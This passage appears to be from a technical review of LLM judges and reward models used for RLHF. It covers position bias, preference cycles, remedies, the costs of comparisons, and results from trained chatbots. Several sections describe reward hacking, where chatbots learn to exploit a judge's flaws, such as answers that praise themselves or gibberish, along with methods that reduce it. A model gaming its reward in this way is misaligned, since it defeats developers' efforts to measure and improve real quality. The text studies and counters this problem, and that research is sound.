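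This sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. A new category that resembled the wrong answer took probability mostly from that answer, which improved the odds of the right one. In Xu, Dong and colleagues' pet example, "feline" should likewise take probability from "cat" rather than "dog".

Rankings can also depend on how the question is phrased. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), researchers asked models to list options from worst to best instead of best to worst. Every model reproduced its original order less than 45% of the time.

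In a trained multi-response judge, the causal mask lets a new response affect only the responses that come after it. Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is.

### Checking triples for cycles

If a judge compared three responses in pairs and picked each winner by tossing a coin, the cycle rate would be 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two GPT models on answers from four sets of three chatbots. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for long answers to questions. All the judges in the table are zero-shot.

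| Study | Judge | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models | 0.0% |

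GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the rate expected from coin tossing. On more than 96% of the prompts, the verdict in at least one of its three comparisons depended on the order of the responses. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when all three chatbots were about equally good. Some of its cycles remained even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the responses were swapped, so position bias is not the only cause.

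The zero in the last row depends partly on the method. Brocai and Becker treat a flipped verdict as a tie, so a cycle requires three verdicts that each stay the same when the order of the texts is swapped. Most of the violations they found were cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to detect, but the combined difference between A and C is large enough. Their judges also compared texts on a fairly specific quality, such as how easy a text is to understand, whereas deciding which answer is "better" can mix standards that rank responses differently.

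Human votes contain cycles too. To build their video benchmark, Yang and colleagues combined many people's votes into 57,998 pairwise preferences, then dropped 22% of them to remove the cycles.

Inconsistent verdicts can change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one fixed baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots using each one as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of them kept the same rank. However, the win rates averaged over all prompts contained no outright cycles.

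### How much the flips matter

Brocai and Becker argue that these tests make judges look worse than they are. In the Bradley-Terry model, let Δ be the difference in strength between two texts. Reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

A flip is probably a real mistake when Δ is large, but it is weak evidence about the judge when Δ is near zero, because both verdicts are then almost equally likely.

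Their results support this. The judges other than Gemma-3-4B changed their verdicts on 22 to 43% of the closest quarter of pairs and 3 to 16% of the furthest quarter. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across all the judges and both datasets, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency did.

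The argument is strongest when a judge ranks many texts and its errors can cancel out. A preference for assertive writing biases the verdicts in the same direction every time, so more comparisons won't remove it. Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares chatbots of similar quality.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

A scalar head scores each response separately, so its verdict can't change when two responses swap places, its preferences can't form a cycle, and adding a third response can't change the scores of the first two. This consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are accurate, since a program that scored responses by word count would be equally consistent. After training on UltraInteract, Mahan and colleagues' scalar head was just as consistent but scored below chance on RewardBench's Reasoning section.

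Another problem with zero-shot ratings is that they often tie. Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare responses of equal quality, so that a tie was the right answer. Separate ratings tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges called a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases. Frequent ties lower accuracy when one response is better. On MT-Bench, where Jeong and colleagues used whole-number ratings, GPT-4o was 17 points less accurate when it rated responses separately than when it read them together. On RewardBench Chat, they averaged the possible ratings by probability, which makes exact ties rare, and the gap was only 4 points. The two benchmarks also contain different material, so ties may not explain the whole change.

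### Remedies and what they cost

Averaging the verdicts from both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, doubles the number of runs. Suppose a judge gives the first-placed response a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.55 when B comes first. In the second order, A gets 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so

averaged preference for A = (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575

The verdicts from the two orders contradict each other, and their average favours A only slightly. Averaging works better for judges that are already fairly good. In Xu, Ruis and colleagues' experiment, averaging the two orders instead of choosing one at random reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent triples by 17 to 44%, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

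Averaging over orders takes more computation for a judge that reads many responses at once, because four responses have 24 possible orders. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) proposes combining the scores from several orders. Each additional order requires another full run, which uses up some of the time saved by reading the responses together.

Changing the instructions takes less computation but is less reliable. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that asking for written reasoning reduced position bias but produced more inconsistent triples. Allowing ties made both problems worse, and a checklist helped only slightly.

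Shuffling the responses during training requires no extra computation when the judge is in use, but doesn't force it to give the same verdict in both orders. *J1* (2025) adds a reward for consistent verdicts when it trains Llama models to reason and judge. This reward requires judging training pairs in both orders.

Developers can also design the model so that the order of the candidates doesn't affect its verdict. Zhang and colleagues did this with vector scores, and Bito and colleagues almost completely achieved it for recommendations. In both designs, the model no longer reads the candidates together, and Bito and colleagues' design also lost some ranking quality.

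Another approach is to collect many pairwise verdicts and fit one score per response. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coding agent's attempts at the same task. The judge sees each pair in random order and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong, and a weighted Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into scores. The scores always form a single order, even if the verdicts are inconsistent. Comparing every pair requires many more judgements as the number of responses grows. For leaderboards, Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a tournament that matches a new chatbot with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20, the new chatbot faces about five opponents instead of 19.

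*OSCAR* (2026) adds a term for position to such a fit. In a simplified version with one judge, the log-odds that the first-placed response wins equal its score advantage plus a position bonus. In the worked case above, these log-odds are 0.85 with A first and 0.20 with B first. Half their difference gives A's advantage, 0.32, and half their sum gives the position bonus, 0.52, so position affected this judge more than the difference between the responses did.

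None of these corrections targets a judge's bias towards assertive or elaborate writing. Jeong and colleagues address this bias with PrePair, in which the judge writes a separate assessment of each response, then uses those assessments when comparing the responses. On the adversarial pairs, PrePair raised accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 39.2% to 48.6% for the trained Prometheus-2, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3 points. PrePair needs one extra run per response, although the judge can reuse each assessment in later comparisons.

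## Results when the judge supplies the training reward

A judge that is more accurate on labelled pairs doesn't always train a better chatbot. In one experiment, a scalar head was 7 or 8 points more accurate than a joint-comparison judge on pairs of creative texts, yet the joint judge trained the better writer. In other studies, judges that reason in writing trained better chatbots than scalar heads did, even when the reasoning judges scored each response alone. Most of these comparisons also change the judge's size, its training data or the training algorithm, so they are weak evidence about the effect of reading responses together.

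### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Reinforcement learning changes the responses that the judge assesses. The chatbot tries many answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so answers that the judge overrates can become common even if they were rare at first. Suppose a judge ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but overrates any answer that ends by praising itself. A test set with few such answers would barely reveal the fault, but training could soon fill the chatbot's output with them. Best-of-N sampling has a milder form of this problem, as the falling oracle scores in *GRAM* showed.

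One remedy is to train the judge on responses from the chatbot it will later assess. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) did this with a judge that reasons in writing, and found that judges trained on other responses gave less useful rewards. A small Qwen chatbot also improved more with rewards from the paper's judge than with rewards from a released scalar head. However, the judge had 32 billion parameters and the scalar head had 8 billion, and the paper stresses that the judge must be much stronger than the chatbot.

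Reinforcement learning also needs a number for each response, and the spacing between the numbers matters. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the group average and discourages those below it. If one judge scores three responses 9, 8 and 2, and another scores them 9, 3 and 2, both rank the responses in the same order and so have the same pairwise accuracy. But the average is 6.3 for the first judge and 4.7 for the second, so GRPO reinforces the middle response under the first judge and discourages it under the second.

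*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judge on Chinese creative writing. Its joint judge reads two texts, writes criteria and a critique, and scores each text from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Scalar head | Joint judge with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing | 64.7 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy on everyday writing | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 92.9 | 87.4 |
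| Writing score after training a base model (1.23 before) | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Writing score after training a fine-tuned model (3.31 before) | 3.69 | 3.93 |

The base model trained with the scalar head sometimes wrote gibberish, and its needless explanations of its own work were seven times as long as the other chatbot's. It still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, by 8.87 to 8.29. The writing scores in the table come from another reward model, which Jia, Yang and colleagues found to agree well with people. When people compared the two fine-tuned chatbots directly on 166 requests, they preferred the one trained with the joint judge 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties, so the lead could be due to chance.

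The two judges also had different training data, about 200,000 pairs for the scalar head and 10,000 selected pairs for the joint judge. The difference in their reward rules may matter more. The joint judge gave each text +1 if it beat a reference text and −1 otherwise, so extreme scores brought the chatbot no extra reward. The scalar head's rewards had no such limit. Applying the joint judge's rule to the scalar head's scores would show whether the rule or the joint reading prevented the gibberish.

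### What comparisons cost

Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 runs. These are the numbers for a group of eight.

| Method | Runs of the judge |
|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 28 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 |
| Compare each response with four others | 32 |
| Compare each response with the next, in a circle | 8 |
| Compare seven responses with the eighth | 7 |
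| Put all eight responses in one input | 1 |

Yang and colleagues used the last method to train their chatbot. Comparing every pair gives the most detailed rewards of the pairwise methods. *SERL* (2025), for example, sets each response's reward to its share of wins against the rest of the group, counting only comparisons between responses of similar length.

Using one response as a fixed reference takes less compute but loses detail. Jia, Yang and colleagues pick the reference at random from the group. If the reference is the third best of eight, the top two responses get +1 and the rest get −1, so the fourth best gets the same reward as the worst. If the reference is the best or the worst, nearly all the rewards are the same, and the method discards the prompt.

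The reference can also come from outside the group, which takes eight runs. *Writing-RL* (2025) compares the chatbot's text with a high-quality one and puts the chatbot's text second to make the reward harder to earn, assuming that judges favour the first position. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favoured the second position on summaries, this order would make the reward easier to earn.

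Judging time depends on how long each run takes as well as the number of runs, and a written verdict takes much longer to produce than a single number. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) timed three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's own judge, also called IRPM, reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score. RM-R1 reads two responses and reasons before choosing one.

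| Judge | Training the judge | Training the chatbot | Judging time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

The scalar head took 59 hours in total, IRPM took 129 and RM-R1 took 168. IRPM's advantage over RM-R1 would grow if a developer reused the judge to train several chatbots.

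### Learning separate written scores from pairs

A generative judge that scores responses separately normally needs ratings of single responses for training, and these are more expensive to collect than preferences. IRPM and a similar method, PaTaRM, use preference pairs instead. They train the judge by comparing its scores for the two responses in a pair, but the judge reads each response separately.

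*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write several assessments each of the chosen and rejected responses. In each assessment, the judge applies some fixed criteria and some it writes for the prompt, then gives a score. An assessment of the chosen response gets a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an assessment of the rejected response gets one if its score is below the chosen response's average. Suppose the chosen response averages 7.1 and the rejected one 5.2. An assessment that scores the chosen response 8.2 is 3.0 above the rejected average and gets a reward of 1.4. If the margin were 2 or less, the reward would be 1.2. An assessment that scores the rejected response 7.2 gets nothing, because that is above the chosen average.

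IRPM uses rewards of +1 and −1 and demands a wider margin when annotators had a stronger preference. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge with the Bradley-Terry probability itself, averaged over all pairs of sampled scores:

reward = average of σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

This reward keeps rising as the gap between the judge's scores widens, even after the order is right. The judge kept spreading its scores further apart until training collapsed.

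Jian and colleagues trained scalar heads using the same data and language models as PaTaRM. For the last column, a small Qwen chatbot wrote eight answers, the judge picked one, and GPT-4.1 compared that pick with an answer from GPT-4.1-nano. The column shows how often the judge's pick won. A random pick won 14.2% of the time.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hardest part | Best of eight, win rate |
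|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 | 14.7 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 20.0 |
| Scalar head, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 | 15.7 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 | 20.3 |

The scalar heads scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench but picked worse answers, so choosing a judge by its RewardBench score would have been a mistake for this chatbot. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the win rates differed by less than a point. Joint comparison cannot explain PaTaRM's lead, because both designs read one response at a time.

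Jian and colleagues tested joint reading separately by giving the trained PaTaRM judges both responses in one input. RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the smaller judge and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the larger one. The smaller judge gained 7 points on Reasoning and lost about 1 on Safety. Each judge's weights were the same in both tests, so this is unusually clean evidence of a modest benefit from joint reading, although fewer ties may explain some of the gain.

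Song and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the input matters less than the written reasoning. They trained three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 preference records.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Written critique, one response (IRPM) | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Written reasoning, both responses | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

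The two judges that generate text score almost the same on average, whereas in Yang, Cheng and colleagues' translation tests the joint judge scored 16 points higher than the separate one. IRPM was trained on human preferences and got half credit for ties, so much of the 16-point gap probably came from the separate translation judge's poorer labels and its ties.

### Chatbots trained with these judges

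For reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with a released scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, rather than with their own matched scalar heads. On IFEval, which tests whether a chatbot follows instructions that a program can check, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.1% before training, 46.7% after training with Skywork and 49.2% after training with PaTaRM. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 89.0% before training, 89.8% with Skywork and 90.9% with PaTaRM.

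PaTaRM had a bigger lead for the smaller chatbot on InfoBench, another test of instruction following, with 84.3% against 78.7%. But the overall score of 78.7% is higher than the scores on both the easy and hard parts of the test (77.1% and 73.6%), so at least one of these three figures must be wrong.

Song and colleagues tested their chatbots on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Training with IRPM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than training with either a released 27-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model or a pairwise judge called RRM. Averaging four IRPM scores per response raised the result to 56.6%, above RM-R1 with similar compute. Written reasoning helps most on questions with right answers, like those in this exam, so the gain could be smaller on everyday requests.

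The scalar baseline is again a released model trained on different data. Song and colleagues also trained a matching scalar head and used it to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning in their timing test, but they report only how long this took. That chatbot's exam score would be a much fairer comparison.

### Improving the scalar head instead

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the scalar head but change how it is trained. They trained the judge on Skywork80K, a preference dataset, then used it to reward a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chatbot on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback, which were outside the judge's training data. They did not penalise the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. A "gold" reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback also rated the chatbot's responses. Judge scores that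 rise while the gold scores fall are a sign of reward hacking.

Existing remedies only partly worked. A scalar head with an added text-prediction loss, like the one in *GRAM*'s comparison, improved gold scores in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N sampling the scores fell as the number of candidates grew. A method that separates quality from length had the opposite problem.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues add a second head that predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both heads use the same vector h for a response, and they train together on

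loss = −log σ( w · (h_chosen − h_rejected) ) + ‖V h − ratings‖²

Here w is the ordinary scalar head and V is the new one. The first term is the ranking loss, and the second is the squared error of the predicted ratings. If the model relied only on length to tell chosen from rejected responses, it would predict correctness badly and the second term would stay high. When scoring responses, the ordinary head alone works about as well as both heads together, so each response still takes one run of the model.

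With this training, the gold scores kept rising in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 candidates. The ratings covered only responses that were already in the preference data, so the gain came from more detailed labels and not from more text. Accuracy improved as well:

| Test | Ordinary scalar head | Trained with the second head |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 71.0 |
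| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| RewardBench, Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| RewardBench, Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| HHH-Alignment, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 73.4 | 83.2 |

These gains of 3.5 to 9.8 points are about as large as those from switching to a label-token judge in *GRAM*, though the models and data differ. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o also compared chatbots trained with the two kinds of scalar head. The chatbot trained with the two-head model won 76% of the comparisons when the judges were trained on 40,000 pairs and 71% when they were trained on 400,000. The prompts came from the same source as the judges' training data, so the win rates don't measure performance on new data.

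Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions,

average predicted rating ≥ c × overall score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.4, a response with an overall score of 2 has an average predicted rating of at least 0.6. This guarantee is limited, because a chatbot could find responses whose predicted ratings are also too high, and a large ε would make the bound useless.

The second head may also matter less with larger models. When the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, even the ordinary scalar head showed no clear reward hacking on the new prompts, although the two-head version still did better. None of these experiments included a joint-comparison judge.

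### What developers have chosen

For chat requests without checkable answers, NVIDIA chose a joint judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads two responses and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It rates each from 1 to 5, then gives a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two ratings are equal, the ranking separates them:

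new rating of first = rating + (3.5 − ranking)

new rating of second = rating + (ranking − 3.5)

Two responses rated 4 with a ranking of 2 would end up with 5.5 and 2.5.

The chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 runs, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. Each response appears first in one pair and second in another, and its reward is the average of its two ratings. This balances position bias, but a response between two weak neighbours may get higher ratings than it would between two strong ones.

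NVIDIA says it chose the design because generative judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. It cites earlier research, including the HelpSteer3 project, whose generative judge was hardly better than the scalar head on chat. The argument is also a stronger case for written reasoning than for joint comparison, since a judge can reason about one response at a time.

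NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge but goes back to comparing every pair to keep the training signal accurate. The developers evidently thought the accuracy justified the extra comparisons, but they don't report a comparable result for the circle.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) compares a pairwise judge with a scalar one, using about 262,000 human-labelled pairs. It reports that the chatbot could move far from its starting point without reward hacking, and attributes this to the pairwise judge. The training algorithm was also pairwise, so the judge may be only part of the cause.

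Technical reports like NVIDIA's describe the method the developers chose but rarely show how the alternative would have performed. NVIDIA could test its choice by training the same chatbot twice more with the same preference data and length controls, once using a scalar head and once using a judge that reasons about each response alone.
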